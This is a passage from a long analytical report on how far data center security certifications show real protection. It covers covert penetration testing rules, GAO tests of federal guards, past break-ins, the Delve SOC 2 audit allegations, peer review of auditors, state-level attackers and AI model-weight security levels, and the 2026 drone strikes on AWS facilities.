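| | FedRAMP Class B | FedRAMP Classes C and D | NIST's high baseline | Defense Department IL5 and IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-8: penetration testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CA-8(1): an independent tester | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CA-8(2): red-team exercises | No | Yes | No | Yes |
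| CA-8(3): attempts to enter the facility | No | No | No | Yes |

The high baseline is NIST's starting list of controls for systems whose failure would do the most harm. It also leaves out CA-8(3), according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, so FedRAMP didn't weaken NIST's list by omitting it. IL5 and IL6 are the Defense Department's levels for its more sensitive cloud services. Their entries come from myctrl.tools' *CA — Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*.

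FedRAMP comes closest to requiring a covert entry test. Its control CA-8(2) requires red-team exercises, in which testers imitate an adversary. The provider chooses the exercises, so they could include an attempt to enter a data center or be limited to networks and email.

For the older rules, FedRAMP (2022) published guidance on penetration tests with six mandatory "attack vectors", meaning routes that an attacker might take.

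| Route | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| From outside to the company | Sends deceptive emails to administrators and managers |
| From outside to the cloud service | Attacks it over the public internet |
| From a customer to the management systems | Uses a customer's account to try to reach the provider's own controls |
| From one customer to another | Uses one customer's account to try to reach another's data |
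| From a mobile app to the service | Acts as a user of the app, if there is one |
| From software on customers' premises to the service | Tests any such components that customers need |

None of the six mandatory routes involves physically entering a building. The guidance does list unauthorized physical access among the threats to consider, and a test plan has to account for "physical penetration". The assessor may also add routes. But the guidance defines a penetration test as a test of "technical security controls", and an assessor could cover all the mandatory routes from a desk. It also lets a service skip layers that it inherits from an authorized host, so a software company on AWS wouldn't have to test physical entry to AWS's data centers. The 2026 control list places penetration testing under FedRAMP's rules on detecting vulnerabilities.

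Under PCI DSS requirement 11.4, companies must run "internal" and "external" penetration tests every year and fix what the testers find, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CA-8*. "Internal" and "external" refer to the network, not the building. Telehouse's assessment left out requirement 11, so it didn't include even a network test.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 allow covert entry tests but don't require them. Because a company writes its own SOC 2 controls, a data center operator could include a yearly covert test, and the auditor would check that it took place. Digital Realty's list of controls doesn't include one. The guide for ISO 27001 auditors lets them use attempts to do what a control prohibits as evidence, but doesn't require such attempts.

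The Defense Department has a stricter rule for buildings with systems connected to its own network. Its checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Physical Penetration Testing* (2025), requires periodic, unannounced attempts to enter key computing facilities. The inspector should record a fault if a site hasn't completed a test in the past 12 months. The checklist also recommends using testers the site's staff don't know. The department rates a missing test "low" severity, so a site may not treat it as urgent.

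### Guards at federal offices

The best recent figures on how guards perform in covert tests come from offices, not data centers. The Federal Protective Service oversees about 13,000 contract guards, who screen visitors at some 2,500 US government buildings. In 2024, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, tried to get past these guards with a prohibited item in a bag: a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife.

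GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that guards missed the object in 13 of the investigators' 27 attempts (48%) at 14 buildings. All 14 buildings had offices that the public visits, such as Social Security and tax offices, and 11 were in the government's two highest risk levels. GAO chose the buildings for variety and warns that the results don't represent all federal buildings. Even with a random sample, 27 attempts would only have placed the true rate between about 30% and 70%.

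The Federal Protective Service's own covert tests support the result. GAO reviewed 529 of them from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and discarded 41 with unclear or missing details. Guards missed the object in about half of the remaining 488. In 2010, GAO reported that guards had missed 35 of 53 objects in the Service's earlier tests.

Records alone would have given a better impression of the guards. The agency's procedures call for monthly inspections of guard posts and monthly checks of guards' training and certificates. The guards also found more than 750,000 forbidden objects over the same four years, but nobody knows how many they missed, so a detection rate can't be calculated from that count. It can be calculated from the covert tests because the testers know what was in every bag.

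A covert test is less useful if nobody works out why the guard failed. In more than 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, the agency recorded the cause in its database as "human factor". Some written accounts described more specific problems, such as faulty equipment or a poorly done second search. Guards who failed in similar ways also got different training, partly because contractors could choose whichever course was convenient. In August 2023, the agency began reviewing and approving contractors' plans for correcting failures.

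The agency didn't dispute the results. Its director, Kris Cline, told a House subcommittee that "a big priority for us right now is to get this fixed", according to FEDagent's *New Scrutiny on Protecting Federal Buildings*. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. Three concerned better test data, training that matches the cause of a failure, and regular analysis of the results, and the fourth concerned a troubled computer system for tracking guards. All four were still open after the department's updates in May 2026. The agency had sent GAO a memo promising to document and analyze every test, but the memo didn't explain who would do the analysis or how.

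The 48% figure doesn't apply to data centers. The investigators were allowed to enter these offices like anyone else, so the tests measured how well guards search bags, not whether they would admit a stranger. A data center admits far fewer people and often has card readers and eye scanners as well as guards. Many data centers may not search bags at all, and FedRAMP doesn't even require the exit checks in PE-3(2).

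Inspections and training records can look acceptable even when guards miss half of what they should find, and data center auditors rely on the same kinds of evidence. A single passed test is also weak evidence that guards are effective. Guards who miss half of all objects would pass one test half the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

### The C I Host robberies

C I Host, a Dallas hosting company, rented out server space on the third floor of a brick building in Chicago. Its website advertised card readers, biometric access controls, key pads, double-locking entrances, several layers of cameras, and surveillance of the whole perimeter and roof. Intruders still broke in at least four times in just over two years, according to police records and customers' accounts cited in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* (Goodin, 2007).

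| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | A break-in |
| September 2005 | A break-in through a wall |
| September 2006 | A robbery in which an intruder threatened an employee with a gun and tied the employee up |
| October 2007 | A robbery in which at least two masked intruders came through a wall, attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers |

Estimates of the losses vary. Miller (2007), in *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*, valued the servers stolen in 2007 at $15,000, but Goodin reported that figure as a single customer's loss. Another customer, James Ruffer, valued two servers and a router at $20,000. Ruffer estimated that a dozen or more customers had lost about $750,000 in equipment and business, according to Miner (2007), in *Insecure Servers*. Several customers complained that C I Host first blamed the outage on a faulty router and took days to admit the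 robbery.

The company's lawyer objected to calling all four incidents robberies, because the thieves hadn't used violence or threats in two of them. He also said the thieves probably knew the building and the company's operations. That is plausible, since they cut the wall in the right place and took only the more expensive machines from Ruffer's locked cabinet. But insiders are a normal risk for a data center, so this doesn't do much to excuse the company.

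C I Host may well have had every device on its list, but most of them protected doors or recorded events, and the intruders came through a wall. An auditor who observed the card readers and cameras would have found them in place. SOC 2 didn't exist yet, but an auditor making the same observations for a SOC 2 report today could also miss a weak wall. A covert test probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because it wouldn't make sense for a client to pay a tester to cut through the wall. An engineer's inspection of the walls would have been more useful.

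However, a covert test might have revealed a problem with the guards. Miner went in with a customer while reporting the story. The guard checked the customer's identification, ignored Miner, let both into the server room and went back to an office. Most of the servers there were on open racks. The visit provided better evidence about the escort rules than the website did, though Miner wasn't there to test the guard.

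Thieves don't always have to enter a data center to steal equipment meant for one. In the summer of 2026, investigators near Chicago recovered two trailers containing $1.3 million worth of data center equipment and copper wire stolen in Alabama and Florida, according to Fortune (2026). A covert test of a building would not reveal weak security during transport.

### Arrests, permission and cost

Covert tests can be dangerous. After a robbery like those at C I Host, a night employee has good reason to treat any intruder as a threat, and can't know that a tester was hired to break in. A tester may also meet armed police, who have to judge in the dark whether the tester is a threat.

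Testers can end up in jail even if they stay calm and carry the right papers. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire, the FedRAMP assessor, to test five locations, including at night. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, got into every building, "often by trivial means". At one building, a state trooper found them, confirmed their authorization and let them continue. According to the statement, their contact sent congratulations the next morning.

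An alarm went off during a test at the Dallas County Courthouse on September 11, 2019, and the testers waited for the police. Six officers checked the testers' papers and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them arrested. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and possession of burglary tools, for which they faced up to seven years in prison.

In October, prosecutors reduced the burglary charges to trespass, according to Cityview's *Charges Significantly Reduced in Dallas County Courthouse Incident* (2019). The testers were cleared of all charges at the end of January 2020, as Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) reported. They sued the county and the sheriff, who agreed on January 21, 2026 to pay them $600,000. Diaz's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*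 (2026) includes their lawyer's description of the settlement.

The dispute was about who could give permission. Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The Associated Press (2019) reported that one state senator argued the courts couldn't authorize break-ins at buildings they neither owned nor guarded, and that another said the tests had put officers and testers at risk. The senators had a point about ownership, but the testers had done nothing wrong, because they had relied on a client whose authority over the building was in dispute.

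Iowa's chief justice then banned break-ins and after-hours entry in the courts' security tests and required administrators to consult local officials, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court Prohibits Courthouse Security Test Break-ins*. De Mercurio and Wynn object that these limits rule out the only kind of test that revealed the weaknesses. They have a commercial interest in such tests but are probably right that a daytime visit with advance notice would have found less.

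Getting permission is even more complicated in a rented data center. CoreWeave can't authorize someone to get past a landlord's guards, and neither can an AI company that rents servers from CoreWeave. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance makes the cloud provider responsible for getting approval from leaseholders, hosting companies and anyone else a test might affect. In a shared building, that could include every tenant, because a successful tester may end up next to their machines. But each person who knows about the test could warn the guards. The Iowa courts didn't tell local police about their test for this reason, according to Diaz, and that secrecy contributed to the arrests. A reasonable compromise is to tell very few people, including someone with clear authority over the building who will answer the phone at night.

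Covert tests also cost money, and operators get little credit for them. An operator has to pay specialists and lawyers, and the result applies to one building on one night. A company that wanted five attempts at each of its 25 data centers would need 125 tests. If the tester gets in, the operator has a written record of a failure that an auditor might ask to see. Since no regime requires covert tests, an operator can skip them without risking its certificates.

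Some organizations run such tests anyway. In *A Message of Support* (Kennedy, 2019), the testing firm TrustedSec says organizations around the world regularly run physical penetration tests, though it sells these tests and doesn't single out data centers. Data center operators may run them too but not disclose it, because publishing the results could help an intruder.

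## The Delve allegations: who checks the auditors

A customer who reads "No exceptions noted" in a SOC 2 report has to trust that the auditor carried out the test. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of SOC 2 reports contained results for tests that nobody had performed. The writer accused Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits, and the firms that signed its customers' reports. Delve denies the allegations.

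Delve's customers were mostly software start-ups, and the case is not evidence that any large data center operator's report was false. But an operator's report is the same kind of document, and its readers don't see the auditor's working papers.

### The leaked drafts

The writer, who uses the name DeepDelver, works for a former Delve customer and investigated with people from other customers. According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), someone emailed several hundred customers in December 2025 to warn them that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was public. The group analyzed copies of 575 files, made up of 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of which were Type 2.

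The same sentence about security software appears in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. This is strong evidence of a common template, though a search for one sentence can't measure how much of each report is identical. Reused text also doesn't prove fraud. The attestation for Telehouse names the wrong company in one line, but nobody has suggested that its assessor skipped the site visit.

The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports. According to the reports, none of the companies had a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to its key staff, so the auditor couldn't test the controls those events would trigger. If each company had a one-in-20 chance of losing a customer during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be 0.95^259, or less than one in 500,000.

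Some drafts also contained the auditor's opinion and test results before customers had added their signature, company description or network diagram. Someone had typed test entries into the spreadsheet, and one resulting draft contained an auditor's report on a company called "g".

All of this concerns drafts, which an auditor could have corrected after doing real tests. DeepDelver therefore compared some drafts with the final reports and found that the only difference was a digital signature, which is the most important evidence against the auditors.

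Other allegations rely more on DeepDelver's own account. They include claims of ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place, and of records for training and background checks that employees never had. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also lists an allegation that reports marked controls as effective when evidence for access reviews was missing. In a data center, an access review is the check that might find that a former employee's badge is still active.

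DeepDelver alleges that over a six-month period more than 99% of Delve's customers used one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, and that both operate from India with almost no presence in the United States. An auditor's location doesn't determine the quality of its work, so it is more relevant that the SOC 2 drafts already contained Accorp's license number, including one that had another firm's name on the cover.

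### Delve's answer and the outcome so far

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company doesn't conduct audits or issue reports. According to Delve, its software collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and supplies a draft report for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network, whose members Delve describes as established, accredited firms.

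Delve also argues that reports resemble one another because many companies adopt the same controls and the auditors provide the templates. It says the ready-made minutes and policies are starting points that customers are responsible for correcting. In a later statement, Delve again denied faking evidence or signing reports.

Both sides therefore agree that Delve supplied draft reports and that other firms signed the final ones, but they disagree about whether those firms tested anything. Delve's answer explains the identical controls and perhaps the identical test procedures, but it doesn't explain why 259 companies would all have lost no customers. The auditors could settle much of the dispute by showing a regulator their working papers, which should include dated evidence and notes for each company.

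The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, has dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). That was a business decision, not a finding of fact. The fraud remains an allegation, and no criminal charge against Delve or action against the license of a firm that signed its customers' reports seems to have become public. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* links Delve to a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, and describes law firms' investigations of that breach. But Captain Compliance promotes a competitor of Delve, and a breach at a customer doesn't prove that the customer's audit was false.

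### A data center operator in the leak

The one SOC 2 report without the shared sentence belongs to Duos Edge, which runs small modular data centers. According to DeepDelver, Duos Edge replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but the controls, tests and conclusions were the same as in the other reports. Many of the security measures in the description therefore had no corresponding test.

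DeepDelver also alleges that the description and management's assertion claimed to cover all five SOC 2 headings, including availability, while the tests covered only security. If so, the auditor tested nothing under criterion A1.2, which covers generators, cooling and fire protection. A customer could have noticed this by comparing the claimed headings with the table of tests. The leaked file may differ from the final report.

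*Duos Edge AI Hosts Congressman Ronny Jackson's Staff*, a company announcement published by CIO Influence about a visit on July 29, 2025, calls Duos Edge's data center in Amarillo, Texas, "SOC 2 Type II compliant". The leaked report covers April to September 2025. If the announcement came out soon after the visit, the claim either relied on an earlier report or was premature.

### Peer review and state licenses

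Only a licensed CPA can sign a SOC 2 report, and a state board of accountancy can revoke the license. Firms that issue these reports must also undergo peer review, in which another CPA firm examines some of their audits and their quality control system. The reviewed firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so peer review has the same conflict of interest as the audits.

Peer review is also slow. A firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it joins the program or should have joined, and later reviews are due about every three years. A firm that issues 1,000 reports a year could therefore issue 1,500 before its first review.

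Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, looked up the public records of 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits.

| Peer review record | Firms |
|---|---|
| Passed, with a public result | 193 |
| Passed with deficiencies | 7 |
| Failed | 4 |
| Reviewed, but the firm keeps the result private | 31 |
| Last review more than three years old | 17 |
| Never reviewed | 9 |

Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which competes with Delve and recommends auditors to its own customers, so Secureframe benefits if buyers worry about auditors. Even so, the figures are fairly reassuring. Only 11 of the 261 firms had a known failure or deficiency, though the private results could include more. Some of the 17 older reviews were still within the normal cycle, but one was over 13 years old.

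A firm that fails peer review doesn't usually lose its license. It may have to take more training or pay an outsider to check its reports before it issues them. The program can expel a firm that refuses to cooperate, and states can take further action. The New York Peer Review Oversight Committee (2026) made significantly more referrals to the state's professional discipline office in 2025, after a rule change. Those referrals cover all kinds of accounting work, and a referral only starts a case. The organization that administers most New York firms' reviews gives the committee limited information, citing AICPA standards.

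State boards may have less power over people who were never licensed, because there is no license to revoke. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that people who pose as CPAs and sign fraudulent reports are breaking state law. However, a prosecutor would have trouble reaching a signer in another country.

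### How the other regimes police their auditors

| Regime | Who can remove an auditor | How the overseer checks the work | Does anyone revisit the building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | State boards, which can revoke a CPA's license | Peer reviewers read audit files | Not normally |
| ISO 27001 | Accreditation bodies, which can suspend or withdraw accreditation | Assessors visit the certification body and watch some of its audits | Only if the overseer happens to watch an audit there |
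| PCI DSS | The PCI Security Standards Council, which can take a firm off its list | The Council reviews assessors' reports | Not normally |
| FedRAMP | FedRAMP, which can withdraw its recognition | FedRAMP reviews the certification package | Not normally |

Accreditation comes closest to providing a second inspection of a building. An assessor from the accreditation body sometimes watches the certification body's auditors work at a client's site. An auditor who never checks locked doors would probably check them that day, because auditors know they are being observed. The assessor also evaluates the auditors rather than repeating the audit, and most clients never receive such a visit.

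A certification body that loses its accreditation could also stay in business, because accreditation is optional and it could keep issuing ISO 27001 certificates to companies whose customers don't check for accreditation. Removal by the PCI Security Standards Council hurts an assessor more, since banks and card brands generally expect companies to use an approved one. It is unclear how often the overseers of ISO 27001, PCI DSS and FedRAMP auditors remove a firm.

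FedRAMP depends partly on oversight of CPAs, because a SOC 2 report can replace a FedRAMP assessment at Class A. A fabricated report could therefore get a cloud service a federal certification.

None of the four regimes routinely sends a second auditor to repeat the first one's physical security tests. If an auditor invented a data center visit and wrote plausible notes about it, a reviewer reading the file would probably believe the notes.

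### The company under audit pays

Because the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor that reports many exceptions may lose the client to a more lenient firm. Software vendors such as Delve can add another conflict of interest, because an auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has reason to keep that vendor happy too.

DeepDelver's account shows how low audit prices can go. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually offered it for $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. When DeepDelver approached Gradient directly, a Gradient director offered both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across both audits, with nothing left for travel to a data center.

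The AICPA's ethics code addresses some of these arrangements. According to *SOC engagements* (Journal of Accountancy, April 2026), the auditor must set the fee, and independence may suffer if a vendor controls it or ties it to other services. Exclusive referrals and vendor-set deadlines can also threaten independence. If safeguards can't reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level, the auditor must not do the audit.

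Auditors reply that the risk of losing their license, being sued or ruining their reputation deters them from signing a false report. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, adds that a CPA can be liable for false claims a third party makes on the CPA's behalf. Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible firms.

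This is a good argument for a firm like KPMG, which would risk its whole audit business to please one data center operator. It is weaker for a small firm that the recipients of its reports have never heard of. Reputation also restrains auditors only if customers read their work, and DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies didn't open the report. Liability is a limited threat too, because a customer who suffered a theft would have to connect it to a test the auditor skipped, usually without seeing the audit file.

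An honest but shallow audit poses even less risk to an auditor's reputation, and nobody is likely to sue over a half-hour walk-through that met the standard. The threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation therefore does more to deter auditors from inventing tests than to encourage them to test thoroughly.

### What the AICPA changed in 2026

The AICPA's concerns became public before DeepDelver's post. In the February article, Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from some firms were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman loses business to cheaper firms, so O'Brien isn't a neutral witness, but DeepDelver described the same pattern a month later.

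In May, the AICPA told peer reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers should ask how the audit firm uses vendors' software and whether it finishes audits implausibly fast. If the risk seems high, they may select several audits, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with each other and with earlier years. Audits fail professional standards if they have identical reports, sample sizes and tests because they weren't designed around each client's risks.

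This change is sensible because a templated report can look fine until someone compares it with another. Comparing five reports would probably have exposed drafts like Delve's if the firms had signed them unchanged. But a firm could still invent tests and vary the wording, and the guidance doesn't call for reviewers to visit the buildings.

From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews at firms that perform SOC 2 audits. The AICPA was considering a "SOC Quality Center", whose members could cite their membership as a sign of quality. It was separately revising the attestation standards. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the revision was still not final after an August discussion of comments.

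### What a reader can check

A customer can start with the firm that signed the SOC report. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends checking the firm's license, independence and peer review status. The AICPA's public search shows whether the firm is enrolled in peer review and when it was last reviewed. If the firm has kept its rating private, the customer can ask for it. For ISO 27001, the customer can check that the certification body is accredited for that standard, and for PCI DSS or FedRAMP, that the PCI Security Standards Council or FedRAMP currently lists the assessor.

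A reader should then compare the description of the building with the tests. If the operator describes guards, cameras and generators, the report should include a test of each. If the operator claims to cover availability, the report should also include tests for A1.2. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) likewise advises readers to evaluate the scope, rigor of testing and findings before they rely on the conclusions.

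Results that seem too convenient are worth questioning. An operator with hundreds of people on staff almost certainly had some employees leave during the year, so an auditor who "could not test" badge removal because nobody left probably didn't look. An opinion signed the morning after the audit period ended would leave little time to examine records from the last weeks. Schellman signed its opinion on Digital Realty about three months after the period ended. It also helps to compare the report with last year's, since the tests should differ somewhat if the building has changed its access system.

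The data center's visitor log might prove that an auditor went to the building, which none of these checks does. Auditors have to sign in like any other visitor, so a customer can ask the operator for the dates when they signed in.

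## State attackers: what certification indicates about resistance

Even an honest and thorough audit may reveal little about whether a data center could withstand a state attacker, meaning an intelligence service or military with money, time, specialists and legal or coercive power that ordinary criminals rarely have. Unlike a thief, who can try another building after meeting a good lock, a state that wants one particular company's data has fewer alternatives and so has reason to keep trying.

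### What a state can bring

| Means | Audited controls that help | What they don't cover |
|---|---|---|
| A recruited employee with a valid badge | Approval and review of access, background checks, entry logs, cameras | What an authorized person intends to do in the room |
| A contractor | Escorts, visitor records | Whether the escort understands the work |
| Altered hardware | Records of deliveries, supplier reviews, inspection of components | Changes that an ordinary inspection doesn't reveal |
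| Interception of emanations, the faint signals that equipment gives off | Perimeters and placement of equipment, which keep outsiders at a distance | The signals themselves |
| Legal compulsion | Encryption, if the customer alone holds the keys | Whether a government can order the operator to cooperate |
| Force | Fences, guards, alarms, fire protection, recovery plans | Military weapons |

An employee recruited by an intelligence service has an approved access request, a current job and a working badge, so Schellman's tests of access requests and departures at Digital Realty would find nothing wrong. Background checks help if the person has a suspicious history, but the service can recruit someone who passed every check years earlier. ISO 27001 calls for checks to continue after hiring, but a search for convictions or debts may not reveal secret ties to a foreign government.

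A rule that two people must be present would be more useful, because a state attacker would then have to recruit or deceive both. None of the four regimes specifically requires such a rule for a data hall.

People can also take some secrets out of the building without carrying any equipment. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, an employee can pass on some valuable technical ideas in a short conversation, and an outsider can learn some by seeing a screen. Searching people for disks at the exit would not prevent either.

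Contractors are harder to control because operators need to let them in, for example to service generators and fire systems. A guard who escorts them can keep them out of the wrong room but probably can't judge what they do to a control panel. In many buildings, the guards also work for a contractor, and the data center's auditor may never examine how that contractor hires.

A delivery record shows when a server arrived and who accepted it, but not whether someone altered it on the way. The inspections in FedRAMP's supply chain controls could reveal a broken seal or an unexpected part, but a change inside a chip would be much harder to find. A landlord's audit may not cover the tenants' machines.

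The regimes offer even less against interception of emanations. No FedRAMP class requires PE-19, the NIST control on this threat. ISO 27001 has a control on interception from cables, but it doesn't limit the signals that may escape from a room. A fence or locked door helps by keeping eavesdroppers away, but it helps less in a shared building, where other tenants have a right to be nearby.

If officers arrive with a valid legal order, a guard who checks their identification, logs the visit and escorts them to the rack has followed the controls. EY CertifyPoint states on AWS's ISO 27001 certificate that the certificate grants no immunity from legal or regulatory obligations. A customer worried about a particular government should consider which country the building is in, which governments have power over the operator, and who holds the encryption keys.

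Physical barriers mainly delay attackers until help arrives. Police can provide that help against a small group with tools, but a military attack would require a military response, which no data center operator can promise.

### The threats that NIST's baselines leave out

NIST openly describes the limits of its low, moderate and high baselines, on which FedRAMP built its original lists. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) identifies five circumstances that the baselines don't address:

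- insider threats within the organization
- advanced persistent threats within the organization
- classified information on its systems
- information that needs specialized protection under a law, regulation or policy
- communication between systems in different security domains

According to NIST, an organization will likely need more controls from the catalog if any of these applies. Almost every data center has employees or contractors who could misuse their access, so this warning applies to more than a few secret projects.

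The baselines still contain some controls that help against insiders. According to myctrl.tools, for example, all three include training on insider threats, though none includes training on advanced persistent threats. A building certified under FedRAMP can therefore still have some protection against a dishonest employee, but NIST's caveat means that the provider can't assume the standard list is enough.

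Even the high baseline reflects how much harm a failure would do, not whether the controls would stop a highly capable attacker. NIST expects organizations to consider specific threats later, when they add or remove controls. A provider may have added strong protection against spies at that stage, but a customer would have to read the provider's security documents to find out.

### SP 800-172

NIST has a separate publication for more capable attackers, SP 800-172. The final draft of its current edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), defines an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with the expertise and resources to attack in several ways, including cyber attacks, physical attacks and deception. Such an adversary keeps trying over a long period, avoids detection and adapts to the defenses. A foreign intelligence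 service fits this definition.

The publication covers controlled unclassified information, which the US government requires people to protect even though it isn't classified. Its requirements are for contractors and other outside organizations that hold it on their own systems in connection with a critical program or a high-value asset. They add to a basic set, SP 800-171, which NIST described in 2021 as "not designed to address the APT" (advanced persistent threat).

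Ross and Pillitteri assume that such an attacker may get past even the best defenses. They therefore aim to make the system hard to enter, limit the damage after someone gets in, and keep essential work going during an attack. Their methods include requiring two people to approve critical operations, isolating important systems, using decoys, and regularly restoring systems to a known state. An access audit, by contrast, mostly checks whether the organization admitted only the people it meant to.

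NIST released the final version on May 13, 2026, with a companion volume on how to assess the requirements. The new version replaces the 2021 edition and expands the requirements on access, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains. The draft had also extended the aims beyond secrecy to keeping information accurate and available.

SP 800-172 has a family of physical protection requirements, but much of it concerns computers and networks, so it isn't a standard for protecting buildings against spies and saboteurs. Under the final version (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), agencies select requirements according to their needs and risks, and aren't expected to select every one. The selected requirements apply only once the agency puts them in a contract. A company that claims to follow SP 800-172 should therefore be able to list the requirements it meets.

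The law firm summary *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) advises contractors to plan for the revised SP 800-172 before the Defense Department adopts it in its contractor certification program. FedRAMP services take their controls from the SP 800-53 catalog, so a FedRAMP certification isn't evidence that a service meets SP 800-172.

US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence come much closer than the four commercial regimes to a standard for resisting spies. Intelligence Community Directive 705 requires a government official to accredit each room, whereas in the commercial regimes the operator hires a private auditor. The specifications under the directive cover the construction of walls, doors and ducts, how well the room contains sound, and how quickly guards must respond to an alarm. They also provide for a specialist to review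 electromagnetic leaks and for security during construction, when someone could hide a device in a wall. Separate rules from the Committee on National Security Systems, CNSS (2022), cover how to choose controls for the computer systems. These rooms are mainly meant to protect secrets, and accreditation wouldn't show that a room could survive a bomb.

### RAND's scale of attackers

A customer can't judge resistance without specifying the attacker. In a report on how AI companies can protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), RAND (2024) proposed a scale with five categories of attacker and five security levels. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to states with great resources, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

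The scale is based on expert judgment rather than measured break-ins. RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies, government specialists and two experts on insiders. It identified 38 ways to attack and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. The published scores are rough averages, and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. RAND also considered only theft and copying of weights, so a building that does well on its scale could still be easy to destroy.

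Despite these limits, the scale is useful because it separates levels of resistance that a certificate can blur. An operator may be able to stop opportunistic criminals but not a routine operation by a foreign intelligence service, or a routine operation but not the service's highest-priority one. SOC 2 opinions, ISO 27001 certificates, PCI DSS attestations and FedRAMP classes don't place a building on such a scale.

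The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft set of requirements for the top security level, at which a system could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Its first version has 43 controls and focuses on facilities, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan for these years ahead. The aim is to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

The standard builds on SP 800-53, which suggests that the catalog is a workable starting point for defending against states, and that the main problem is choosing the right controls and applying them strictly enough. The target date also suggests that even a rich company couldn't bring an ordinary data center up to this level in a few months. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Nevo led the 2024 RAND study, so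 this support comes from someone already committed to the scale.

### The drone strikes on AWS in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was retaliating across the region with missiles and drones after the United States and Israel attacked it. *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Profit, reported that AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a data center in the UAE and caused a fire.

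On March 2, AWS confirmed on its status page that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed nearby and damaged one in Bahrain (reproduced in w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting caused water damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

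| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Objects strike a data center in the UAE, and AWS shuts off its power after a fire starts |
| March 2 | AWS confirms drone damage to two facilities in the UAE and one in Bahrain |
| Later in March | Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain Region again |
| September 15 | AWS announces that it can't restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones |

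AWS divides each Region into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. If one zone fails, the others are meant to take over. In the UAE, the strikes disabled two of the three zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Many customers had planned for the loss of only one, so their recovery plans failed.

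Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, in *Iran's revenge*, helps explain why this design wasn't enough. AWS keeps the zones in a Region physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another so that data can travel between them quickly. That distance is enough to protect the other zones from a fire like the one in Strasbourg, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can reach every zone on the same night.

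Six months later, some customers had permanently lost data. AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other Regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. But Haranas reported that AWS could not recover data that existed only in one UAE zone, and that the Bahrain Region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) also describes permanent losses in both countries.

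### What AWS's certificates could have promised

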